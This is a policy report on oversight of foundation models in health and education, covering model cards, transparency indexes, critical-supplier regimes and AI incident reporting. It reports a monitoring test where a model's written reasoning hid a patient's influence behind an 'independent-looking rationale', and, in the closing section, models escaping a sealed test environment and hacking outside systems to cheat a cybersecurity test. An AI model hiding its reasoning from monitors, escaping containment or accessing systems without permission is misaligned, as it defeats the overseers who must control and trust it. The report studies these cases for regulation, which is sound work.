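| Version history and update notices | Comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a log of changes to the card | The same |
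| Training-data provenance | A mention of "diverse datasets" and filtering | The same |
| Logs | None | None |

On a generous count, the health regulator gets useful information on four of the seven questions and the education regulator on three, but neither gets a full answer to any of them.

**Health advice.** OpenAI tested Astra on HealthBench, a public set of health conversations with criteria for grading the answers, and on a version for clinicians called HealthBench Professional. Longer answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On the clinicians' version, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra scored 68.2 with an average answer of 3,185 characters:

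68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 ≈ 64.7

A regulator comparing two providers' cards would need to know which of these numbers each provider used. OpenAI recommends the clinicians' version for measuring further progress because it thinks the general version is close to its useful limit. That makes sense for a developer, but the general version is more relevant to the symptom checker, which talks to patients. On that version, Astra scored 58.3 after adjustment, 1.3 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The card has no separate score for emergencies, so neither number shows how Astra would respond to chest pain.

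On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the tests. It also added results for two cheaper models. One, GPT-6 Sol, scored 53.2 on the general version of the test, 3.8 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI links the drop to much shorter answers, which cover fewer of the details that the test scores. A small company might well choose the cheaper model for a symptom checker, so a device regulator should check that the maker has read the card's results for that model.

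The card has no section on over-agreement, but a passage about monitoring is relevant. OpenAI tested whether a second AI model could tell what had influenced Astra's answers by reading Astra's written reasoning. In the test called "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers did acknowledge the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

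This is very close to the invented fault. OpenAI reports how well the monitor detected the influence but doesn't report how often the patient's opinion made the advice worse. A device regulator that found the passage would know to test the symptom checker with patients who insist on a harmless explanation, but to find it, the regulator would have to look for health information in a technical section about monitoring.

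**Minors and tutoring.** OpenAI tested Astra on six topics for users under 18, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six. It ran the tests with its protections for young users in place. Some of those protections, such as reminders to take a break, are part of ChatGPT, so pupils using another company's marking assistant may not have them. The card has no section on whether Astra explains school topics such as photosynthesis correctly or gives credit for wrong answers.

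**Changes since the last version.** Most results appear beside those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which helps a maker decide whether to change models. But OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than those it first released. The log at the top of the card records corrections and additions to the document, but not necessarily unannounced updates to the model.

Roughly two-fifths of the card's main text is about what OpenAI calls preparedness, which covers severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Health takes up about 3%. Some of this imbalance is justified, because OpenAI concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without help, and hospitals and schools depend on such systems too. But the card is a web page with no fixed length, so OpenAI could have added a few paragraphs on sycophancy without cutting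 the cybersecurity results.

Other providers have similar priorities. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) assesses the model's safety under two headings, malicious use and loss of control, and adds tests of dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic's cards include some information that OpenAI's lacks. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. In the card for Fable 5, it says that the model did worse than before on some tests involving suicide, self-harm and child safety, and that it largely corrected this through the standing instructions in its own product, claude.ai. An integrator that rents the model writes its own instructions, so it would not automatically get the correction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise shows different safety results for claude.ai and for the model without standing instructions.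 The makers of the symptom checker and the marking assistant need the results without standing instructions. A regulator that looked only at the claude.ai results could think their products safer than they are.

Google's short model cards are hard to use because they refer readers to earlier cards for some of the details. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card sends readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more about known limitations, acceptable uses and how Google evaluated the model. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) likewise refers back to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Google lists cards for four successive Flash models dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026. An inspector would have to follow the references and then guess whether an old limitation still applied.

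The Gemini 3.7 Flash model card contains one sentence of the kind a regulator needs. It states that the model's knowledge extends to March 2026, but that users may find it stops at January 2025 in some fields. The maker of a symptom checker could then test the model on medical guidelines that changed between those dates, and an examination board could test it on a syllabus revised in the same period.

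### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much providers disclose, giving them one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy. The three groups of indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; the model itself; and what happens downstream, including how people use the model and how it affects them.

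The researchers designed the indicators in early 2025, had outsiders review them and invited 23 companies to take part. Seven wrote reports about their own practices, and the researchers wrote reports for six more. They then sent each company its scores and gave it a chance to respond before settling the results in December.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Writer and AI21 Labs also did well. All three high scorers sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments ask more questions than users of free chatbots do.

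The fall in the average does not necessarily mean that companies have become more secretive. Between the two editions, the researchers added indicators about data acquisition, usage and monitoring, so a company could have disclosed as much as before and still lost points. They also scored some companies, including xAI, for the first time. The scores measure only disclosure, so a company could get the point for publishing its test results even if the results were bad.

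Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. Usage figures would help regulators decide how urgently to investigate a fault. A medical device regulator would like to know how many people ask a model about symptoms, and an education regulator how many pupils use it for homework. Only the providers have these figures, and neither state law requires providers to publish them.

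### The labels in American health records

In 2024 the US government tried prescribing the contents of a kind of model card for health software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the systems hospitals and doctors use to keep patients' records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified systems, according to the National Law Review.

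The HTI-1 rule requires developers of certified record systems to provide "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition of such a tool, which covers technology that supports decisions by deriving relationships from training data and then produces a prediction, recommendation or similar output. This definition is broad enough to include a language model that advises on urgency, but the rule would cover the symptom checker only if it came as part of a certified record system.

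The developer had to provide the attributes by the end of 2024. They include who developed and paid for the tool, its intended use, uses it is not suited to, and descriptions of its training and test data. Doctors must be able to read them in plain language within the record system (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). A doctor who sees a warning that a patient may develop sepsis could check whether the tool's developer had tested it on children.

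*Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an informal handbook on clinical AI, puts the number of attributes at 31. The handbook recommends that hospitals ask for them before accepting a new tool. It also says that several academic medical centres have adopted model cards to document the tools they build themselves.

About a year after the deadline, ONC proposed dropping the requirement. Its proposed rule, HTI-5, would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven (Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026)). One revision would "fully remove" what ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* page calls the model card requirements. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the agency's reasons are a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating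 AI. ONC also wants to reduce costs for software developers and healthcare providers.

ONC still describes HTI-5 as a proposed rule. According to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, this change would take effect with the final rule, so the attributes are still required for now.

The complaint about clinical utility is plausible for doctors, since one with ten minutes for each patient is unlikely to read about a tool's training data. But developers had been subject to the requirement for only about a year, which left little time to show any benefit. The attributes may also be more useful to the people who choose a hospital's software than to those who use it. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. Most shoppers ignore these labels most of the time, but someone with diabetes can rely on finding the sugar content in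 the same place on every packet.

A developer that builds a tool on another company's foundation model can pass on only what that company has disclosed about the training data. A developer using GPT-6 Astra could report only the company's statement that the datasets were diverse.

### Who should choose the tests

Publication has advantages over the slower, more selective routes. Every regulator in every country can read the same card, as can schools and clinics that no regulator inspects. Outsiders can also check it. When OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores, anyone who had relied on the old ones could find out, whereas a correction in a confidential file would have reached only the agency that held it.

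The main objection to model cards is that the provider both chooses the tests and evaluates the results. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it. Even an honest provider cannot publish results for a test it did not run. OpenAI, for example, did not run a specific test for sycophancy before releasing its GPT-4o update.

Leaving this choice to providers also penalises the more open ones. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 did worse on self-harm, which gives its competitors something to quote. A provider that ran no such test, or kept the result to itself, would look safer to a school comparing the two cards. Longer cards would not solve this. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* argues that system cards need to tie claims to evidence more rigorously, more than they need extra pages.

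Regulators could reduce the gaps in model cards by agreeing on a short list of questions for every provider. Health and education regulators might ask how often a model accepts a user's mistaken statement, how its results differ between languages, and which results came from the model without the provider's standing instructions. "Not tested" would be an acceptable answer, as long as the provider published it. The questions would have to specify each test closely, or each provider would choose an easy version.

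The Transparency Index filled in reports for companies that had not written their own, then asked the companies to respond. A group of regulators could start the same way without new powers, using published cards and leaving blank whatever they could not find. A large provider might ignore the request to respond, but clinics, schools and the integrators that choose between models would see the blanks.

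For the invented fault, the provider would have to answer the question about mistaken statements again after every update, however small. A score published with the original release would look reassuring on the Monday after the weekend update, but neither product would still be using the model it described.

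## Direct oversight of critical suppliers, on the model of cloud computing

Cloud companies, like model providers, change their systems constantly, so financial regulators began supervising some cloud companies continuously. A critical supplier designation formally places a supplier under direct supervision because many regulated firms depend on it.

Oversight of a designated supplier is ongoing, unlike a one-off demand such as the FTC's orders to makers of AI companions. The supplier reports regularly, tests whether it could recover from a breakdown, allows inspections and usually pays fees for its own supervision. Officials can compare its answers from year to year, and they already know whom to call when something fails.

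### Why banks' suppliers came under supervision

When a bank ran its own computers, a supervisor could inspect them by inspecting the bank. Banks have since moved much of their computing to a few outside cloud companies. The UK Treasury reported in 2022 that more than 65% of British financial firms used the same four cloud providers in 2020. Each firm may have had good reasons for its choice, but none could see how many others relied on the same provider.

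Banks also struggled to check these suppliers themselves. In 2023 the US Treasury found that cloud companies often gave banks too little information to assess the risks. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world, including those of several British banks. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) justifies direct oversight on the grounds that one such disruption could affect many firms or markets at once.

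| | US Bank Service Company Act | EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | UK critical third parties regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A bank outsources a service that the Act covers | European authorities designate the supplier | The Treasury designates the supplier |
| Powers | Examine the work as if the bank did it itself | Request information, investigate, inspect and recommend | Set resilience rules, require reports and tests, investigate and give directions |
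| Sanctions | Mainly pressure through client banks, with formal agreements or orders in some cases | Daily penalties for withholding information or obstructing an inspection | Public censure, or limits on serving financial firms |
| Suppliers covered in December 2026 | No public list | 19 | Nine |

### The United States and the visit to Amazon

Congress passed the Bank Service Company Act in 1962, when banks were starting to send cheque processing and bookkeeping to outside computer centres. Under the Act, banks must tell their federal regulator about such a contract within 30 days, and regulators can examine a supplier without first designating it as critical. American regulators examine the largest suppliers jointly and share part of the report with client banks.

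These examinations can lead regulators to require changes at a supplier. In 2012 Hurricane Sandy flooded a New Jersey processing centre belonging to Jack Henry & Associates, a banking technology company, and the company took too long to restore service. The following year, federal banking agencies made it sign an agreement to improve its disaster recovery.

Amazon was less used to bank examiners. In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond had visited an Amazon site in Virginia that April to examine the company's cloud business. Amazon was wary and wanted to know which documents the examiners needed and how the Fed would use them. An Amazon employee escorted the examiners, who could read some documents on the company's laptops but not take anything away.

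The law gave the examiners access to the building, but they left without copies of documents to compare with what they might find on a later visit. The Fed also had no good way to pressure Amazon. It could have told banks to stop using Amazon's cloud services, but a rushed move would have caused some of the disruption the Fed wanted to prevent.

The bank remains responsible in any case. In July 2019 Capital One disclosed that a hacker had taken data on about 100 million Americans from its systems in Amazon's cloud by getting through a badly configured firewall. The bank's regulator fined Capital One $80 million but did not fine Amazon.

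Examination reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the examiners have learned about cloud companies. How far the Act applies to model providers is also uncertain. It covers "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions", which might include a model that summarises loan applications. But an examiner would be looking at the provider's work for the bank, and would have no reason to ask about medical uses, such as how the model responds to a patient with chest pain.

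### Supplier registers and lead overseers in the EU

DORA has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. It builds its list of critical suppliers from the companies' own records:

1. Each financial company keeps a register of its technology contracts and sends it to its national authority, which passes it on to the European authorities for banking, insurance and securities.
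2. The three authorities combine the registers and assess each supplier. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that they use four criteria. These are the effect that the supplier's failure would have on financial services, the importance of the companies that rely on it, how far they need it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.
3. A supplier that the authorities intend to designate has six weeks to respond.
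4. The authorities designate the supplier and choose one of their number as its lead overseer, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains.
5. The lead overseer requests information, inspects the supplier and recommends changes. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow the recommendations, and must explain any refusal.

The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers on 18 November 2025 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The 19 companies on the list include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

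The registers are useful in themselves because they can include suppliers beyond those a bank contracts with directly. A bank must record the subcontractors that underpin services for its critical or important functions, and assess how hard it would be to replace its direct suppliers. If a bank used a chatbot for customer service, its register might list a software company first, the cloud host second and the model provider third. A bank that used the same model only to draft internal emails might not have to list the model provider.

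A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, this would be:

1% × €36.5 billion / 365 = €1 million a day

A supplier does not incur the penalty for rejecting a recommendation. The lead overseer can publicise an inadequate explanation, and as a last resort national authorities can make financial companies stop using the service.

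A critical supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation, or EU financial companies may no longer use it. But the lead overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the authorities there do not object. The list of critical suppliers includes some EU subsidiaries, but *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that regulators' control over the American cloud companies could still be limited. The same problem would arise with a model provider that had an office in Dublin but kept its test records in San Francisco.

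The findings published so far mostly cover how often suppliers cause problems. The first annual report under DORA attributed a third of ICT failures to third parties (Walker (2026), *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). In November 2026, the ECB found that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks had started with a supplier (EconoTimes (2026), *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*). These figures support the decision to oversee suppliers, but they describe problems at banks, not what inspectors found inside a cloud company.

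### The nine suppliers designated in the UK

In the UK, the Treasury may designate a supplier if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) takes its criteria from section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. They include how important the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of firms that use them. The supplier can object before it is designated. The Treasury makes its final decision within three months of the deadline for objections and tells the supplier which services will be subject to the more detailed rules (Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*).

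The rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no company for 18 months, because they bind a supplier only after it is designated (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, 2026). On 13 July 2026 the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began to oversee companies from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). BlackRock was designated for its investment software, and Form3 for technology that moves payments.

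Designated suppliers must map the people, technology and subcontractors behind each important service, test how they would cope with severe disruption, and assess their own compliance every year. They must also control changes to these services. The regulators can order an independent expert's report and restrict a supplier's business with financial firms, but they cannot fine it.

The first four suppliers had to submit interim assessments within three months, so the regulators should have received them by mid-October. The regulators have not published any findings, and it is too early to tell whether the assessments contain anything that banks did not already know.

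The regulators are still deciding how suppliers should pay for this work. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that they want comments by 19 January 2027 on how to calculate the fees. They have also asked possible candidates for designation about their income from these services. In an earlier consultation, suppliers wanted to limit their compliance costs, while financial firms wanted more accountability and information.

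### Whether a model provider could be next

No specialist model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, was on the EU or UK list in early December 2026, but some listed companies do develop models. Google sells access to its Gemini models through its designated cloud business. Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, and their clouds host models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A lead overseer could therefore already ask a cloud host how it manages the model providers it depends on, but only as far as this affects the host's services to financial companies.

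In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury was still gathering evidence when it replied that spring, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). It has since designated the largest cloud companies but no specialist AI developer.

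The Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability told the committee that the Treasury could legally designate an AI provider if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). But she said that, on the available evidence, financial firms were not yet using generative AI or AI agents in a way that posed a systemic risk. She expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", as firms used them more. If she is right about the evidence, the Treasury's caution in April was reasonable, though it will need to keep checking the risk as banks adopt the technology.

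European officials were more definite at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, where they indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps to run oversight under DORA, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework, but he gave no timetable.

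DORA lets suppliers apply for designation, which brings them under direct oversight. A model provider that sells to 200 banks might rather deal with one overseer than answer 200 separate questionnaires, and some banks might feel safer buying from a supervised company. Designation does not mean the overseer endorses the supplier, however, and the banks would still have to manage their own risks.

For now, supervisors mostly question the banks. American and European regulators have been asking them about AI agents, models built in China and plans for recovering from cyberattacks, according to *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Reuters story. The ECB has recommended that financial companies map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and arrange alternatives, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance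 aux géants de l'IA*. Designating Anthropic as a critical supplier would have given supervisors a formal way to question it about Mythos in April 2026, but not necessarily the right to use the model.

### Concentration, substitutability and sudden failure

The argument for direct oversight of cloud companies has three premises: many firms depend on a few suppliers, those firms cannot easily switch, and a sudden failure would do serious harm. Each applies differently to foundation models in clinics and schools.

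**Concentration.** The premise that firms rely on a few model providers is plausible but poorly measured outside finance. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, the top three model providers accounted for 44% of all those named, compared with 73% for the top three cloud providers. No comparable register exists for clinics or schools. A device regulator could start one by asking every manufacturer which model its product uses, who hosts it, and whether the product calls a dated version. Education authorities would find this harder because nobody registers most school software, but they could collect the same facts from schools or their suppliers.

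**Substitutability.** An integrator can sometimes connect its product to another provider's model in an afternoon, whereas a bank may need years to move its systems to another cloud. But a new model may give a patient different advice, as happened in the asthma experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, while a bank's software should calculate the same balance on any computer. The maker of the symptom checker would therefore have to test the new model thoroughly and might need its regulator's agreement to use it. The marking assistant's maker would face no regulatory review but would have to check that pupils' marks had not shifted.

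The premise of sudden failure is the weakest one for the two invented products. If the model stopped working, the clinics could send patients to a telephone line, and teachers could mark the work themselves. This would be inconvenient, and some patients might wait longer for help, but everyone would know that the software was down. A hospital that used a model to monitor its wards would have a stronger claim to the protection that banks get.

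The weekend update does more harm because nothing appears to have failed. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for less than nine hours a year. After the update, the model could be available all year and still tell patients with chest pain to take an antacid.

### What an overseer would notice

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted banks, airlines and GP surgeries. These regimes can handle this kind of event well. People noticed within minutes, and investigators could trace the crashes to one file. An overseer could have asked beforehand how the company tested its updates and whether it sent them to a few customers first.

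If the UK designated a model provider, the regulators could usefully ask it the same questions: when it had changed the model, who had approved the change, how it had tested the new version and how quickly it could restore the old one. The answers would contain two kinds of information that health and education regulators need, the version history and the update notices. They might also reveal a missing test, such as the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked, but only if an inspector thought to look for it.

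An overseer is much less likely to discover the bad medical advice itself. British oversight covers only the resilience of services to financial firms. Under DORA, the lead overseer also considers the quality of a supplier's services, so it could try to argue that a model provides a poor service if it accepts false statements. It would still have no doctors to judge the chest-pain conversations and no reason to collect pupils' essays. A supplier could therefore pass every resilience test while its model marked those essays unfairly.

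Financial supervisors might come across the fault in a product they do care about. Suppose a bank's chatbot runs on the same model. A customer writes that the bank's security team has called and told him to move his savings to a safe account, which is a common fraud. Before the update, the chatbot would have warned him. Now it agrees that the call sounds genuine and explains how to make the transfer. The bank would soon receive complaints, and its supervisor could ask for an explanation. If the supervisor traced the problem to the model provider, it would also have found why patients were getting bad advice and pupils were getting credit for mistakes.

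Passing this information on could be difficult. In the UK, it is a criminal offence to disclose confidential information received from the financial regulators unless the company consents or the law provides an exception. A device regulator or school inspectorate would have to show that an exception covered it. The European authorities and the British regulators signed a cooperation agreement about critical suppliers in January 2026, but it includes only financial regulators. A supervisor could still publish a general warning about chatbots that agree too readily, without naming the provider. Other regulators could then test for the fault themselves.

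### Designation by several regulators together

Health, education and financial regulators could supervise model providers together. Three European bodies already share the work of designating suppliers under DORA, and three British regulators share the oversight of suppliers in the UK. Under a joint scheme, each regulator would contribute its register of products and its tests. The device regulator might supply conversations about chest pain, and the education regulator unpublished answers from pupils. One team would run the tests after every update and question the provider on behalf of all the regulators.

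The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the UK government introduced in November 2025, is a partial precedent. It would let regulators of essential services, including healthcare, designate critical suppliers, such as a company that runs diagnostic tests for the National Health Service. But the bill covers the security of networks and information systems, so these regulators would have the same difficulty with a model that is secure and available but produces wrong outputs. They would need an additional power to examine how the model behaves. The Treasury could not provide this power by designating the model provider as critical to finance, because its designation criteria and the resulting rules concern the financial system.

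In the EU, a joint scheme would partly duplicate the work of the AI Office, which already supervises model providers. A provider could reasonably object to explaining the same update to two teams. Sector regulators there might do better to give the AI Office their test cases and ask it to run them.

Direct oversight would be expensive. If it required a team of 20 specialists, each costing £150,000 a year including equipment and overheads, the annual cost would be £3 million, or £600,000 for each of five designated providers. A large company could easily pay this and would probably pass the cost on to its customers, including the makers of school software. A smaller provider of open models might not be able to pay, so fees would have to depend on each provider's income, and regulators would have to choose carefully which providers to designate.

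The money could also pay for product testing. At £100 an hour, a clinician would charge £15,000 to read the 3,000 test transcripts in the earlier example, so £3 million would pay for 200 such reviews. These would find faults that arise in the finished products as well as in the model. A joint team would be worth its cost mainly if it received notice of updates and the provider's own test results, which outside testing cannot supply.

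A shared register of suppliers would cost far less than designation and would need no inspectors. Financial companies already record their suppliers, and device manufacturers and sellers of school software could record theirs in the same form. The register would show which products used a model, though not that the model had changed over the weekend. When the first reports about chest pain arrived, the device regulator could look up the symptom checker's model, see that the marking assistant also used it, and find the name of someone to warn.

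## Incident reports and how they reach the right regulator

A register of which products use which model becomes useful only when somebody reports a problem. Incident reports start with patients, clinics and schools, so they can reveal a fault that the model provider has missed. But companies are only required to report events that a law defines as reportable, and most new AI laws address dangers other than bad advice.

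### Incidents, near misses and flaws

An incident is an event in which a product causes harm, such as a patient having a heart attack at home after the symptom checker suggested an antacid. In a near miss, the symptom checker gives the same advice but the patient's daughter calls an ambulance anyway. A flaw report describes a weakness whether or not it has affected anyone. For example, an engineer testing the symptom checker could report that it tends to accept harmless explanations for chest pain. The report would include what triggers the flaw, which a regulator needs to know.

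Reporting an incident means sending an account of it to one authority, while sharing means passing that account on to other authorities and companies. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew reported the near miss and United warned its own pilots, but nobody shared the report with other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

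### Which events companies must report

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses and flaws that have not caused such harm do not count.

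The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a significant drop in accuracy as a malfunction, so the weekend update would probably cause a malfunction in both invented products. The makers would have to report it only if it led to serious harm. A hospital stay can count as serious harm, and the malfunction can be an indirect cause. One of the guidance's examples is a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, which leads a doctor to miss an illness.

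The chest-pain case seems to fit this example well, but the symptom checker is a medical device. Under paragraph 10 of the European Commission's *Article 73*, device makers report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. They report harm to health under device law, which, unlike the AI Act, also covers events that might have led to death or a serious decline in health. The case could therefore still be reportable even though the daughter called an ambulance.

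Wrong marks do not injure anyone, so the marking fault could qualify only as a breach of fundamental rights. The draft guidance limits this category to breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system excluding candidates because of their gender. The maker might have to report the fault if the marking assistant gave boys more undeserved credit than girls because boys stated their mistakes more confidently, but probably not if it gave everyone the same amount of undeserved credit.

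*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) separately requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. If a provider learned that its model had contributed to a patient's death, it would probably have to report it. But the provider may never find out, because the patient's clinic deals with the maker of the symptom checker.

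In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports about general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since adopted such duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both states use the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
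- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A patient's lawyer might argue that a model that dismisses chest pain is out of control, but the model would be behaving in much the way its training had rewarded. The hypothetical fault therefore almost certainly falls outside both state laws, even if several patients die.

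| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Usual deadline | Chest-pain fault | Marking fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU device law | Device manufacturer, to the device authority | 15 days | Yes, including near misses | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Maker of a high-risk system, to the authority where the incident occurred | 15 days | Only a breach of fundamental rights | Only a large-scale breach of fundamental rights |
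| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Provider of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | Yes, if it causes serious harm and the provider learns of it | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developer of a frontier model, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No | No |

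New York has incident reports sent to its Department of Financial Services, which is useful for one sector because the department already supervises banks and insurers. California's emergency office may pass reports on to other state agencies. But if no one is required to report an incident, these offices may have nothing to pass on.

### From a patient to the device authority

Suppose the two products are on sale in the EU. The device-law steps below already apply to the symptom checker:

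1. A patient with chest pain follows the assistant's advice, stays at home and reaches hospital two days later with a heart attack. Unless somebody asks, the hospital's records will not mention the assistant.
2. The patient complains to the clinic that offers the assistant, and the clinic tells the manufacturer.
3. The manufacturer reports to the device authority within 15 days, or within 10 if the patient died or became unexpectedly much worse.
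4. The manufacturer finds that its own software has not changed and asks the model provider for an explanation.
5. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider considers whether the model contributed to the harm. If it thinks so, it reports to the AI Office.

The device authority and the AI Office could then have separate reports about the same patient. The device authority's report would describe the injury, and the AI Office's might describe the update. The words "as appropriate" do not make clear when the provider should also inform a national authority, or which one. The AI Act requires national authorities to notify the Commission of any serious incident, but it is unclear whether this includes an injury that a manufacturer reported only under device law.

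The fourth step is also uncertain, because the manufacturer has no general duty to tell the model provider about the patient. OpenAI gives its EU customers a form for requesting model documentation and asks them to report security incidents immediately through another channel. Neither channel fits a manufacturer that wants to report that its product has started agreeing with patients.

### From a classroom to an authority in another country

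The marking assistant will come under Article 73 only in December 2027, and Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* still lists the guidance as a draft. After that date, a report would travel as follows:

1. A teacher notices that the assistant has given full credit for a wrong answer about trees, and corrects the mark.
2. If the school identifies a serious incident, it must inform the maker and the national authority immediately, which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours. If the maker does not reply within 24 hours, the school takes over its reporting duties.
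3. The maker reports to the authority in the country where the incident occurred, within 15 days. If the breach harms people's collective interests in several countries, it may have only two days.
4. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights and notify the Commission.

This route would probably end at the second step, because a teacher who sees only one class could not tell whether the assistant was discriminating on a large scale. No step includes a school inspectorate, unless the country has also made it the authority for AI in schools.

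After reporting an incident, the maker must investigate it, but must inform the authorities before altering the product in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft guidance, such alterations include software updates and changes to log files. The rule does not bind the company that supplies the model, which could replace the faulty model soon afterwards even if the maker preserved everything under its own control.

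The July 2026 amendment added a different route for products whose maker also developed the underlying model. Under Article 75(1a), as published by the European Commission, the maker reports serious incidents to the AI Office instead of the national authority. The AI Office must then promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the maker or its legal representative is located.

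Suppose an American model provider has its legal representative in Ireland and sells its own marking assistant to schools in Poland. If the assistant discriminates against Polish girls, the provider reports to the AI Office, which informs the Irish authority. Article 75(1a) does not require anyone to inform the Polish authority. The Irish authority is well placed to help inspect the company's office, which may explain the rule, but it can't warn Polish teachers. The AI Office could solve this by sending a copy of the report to every country where the incident occurred, and the amendment does not appear to prevent this. Medical devices are exempt from this arrangement, so their makers still report to the device authority.

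### How the AI Office learned of the hacks of summer 2026

The first serious test of these duties was a hacking incident. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, had broken out of a sealed test environment, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). The models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

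*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI also told the AI Office about the attack. In a second case, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The account does not mention a formal incident report from Anthropic.

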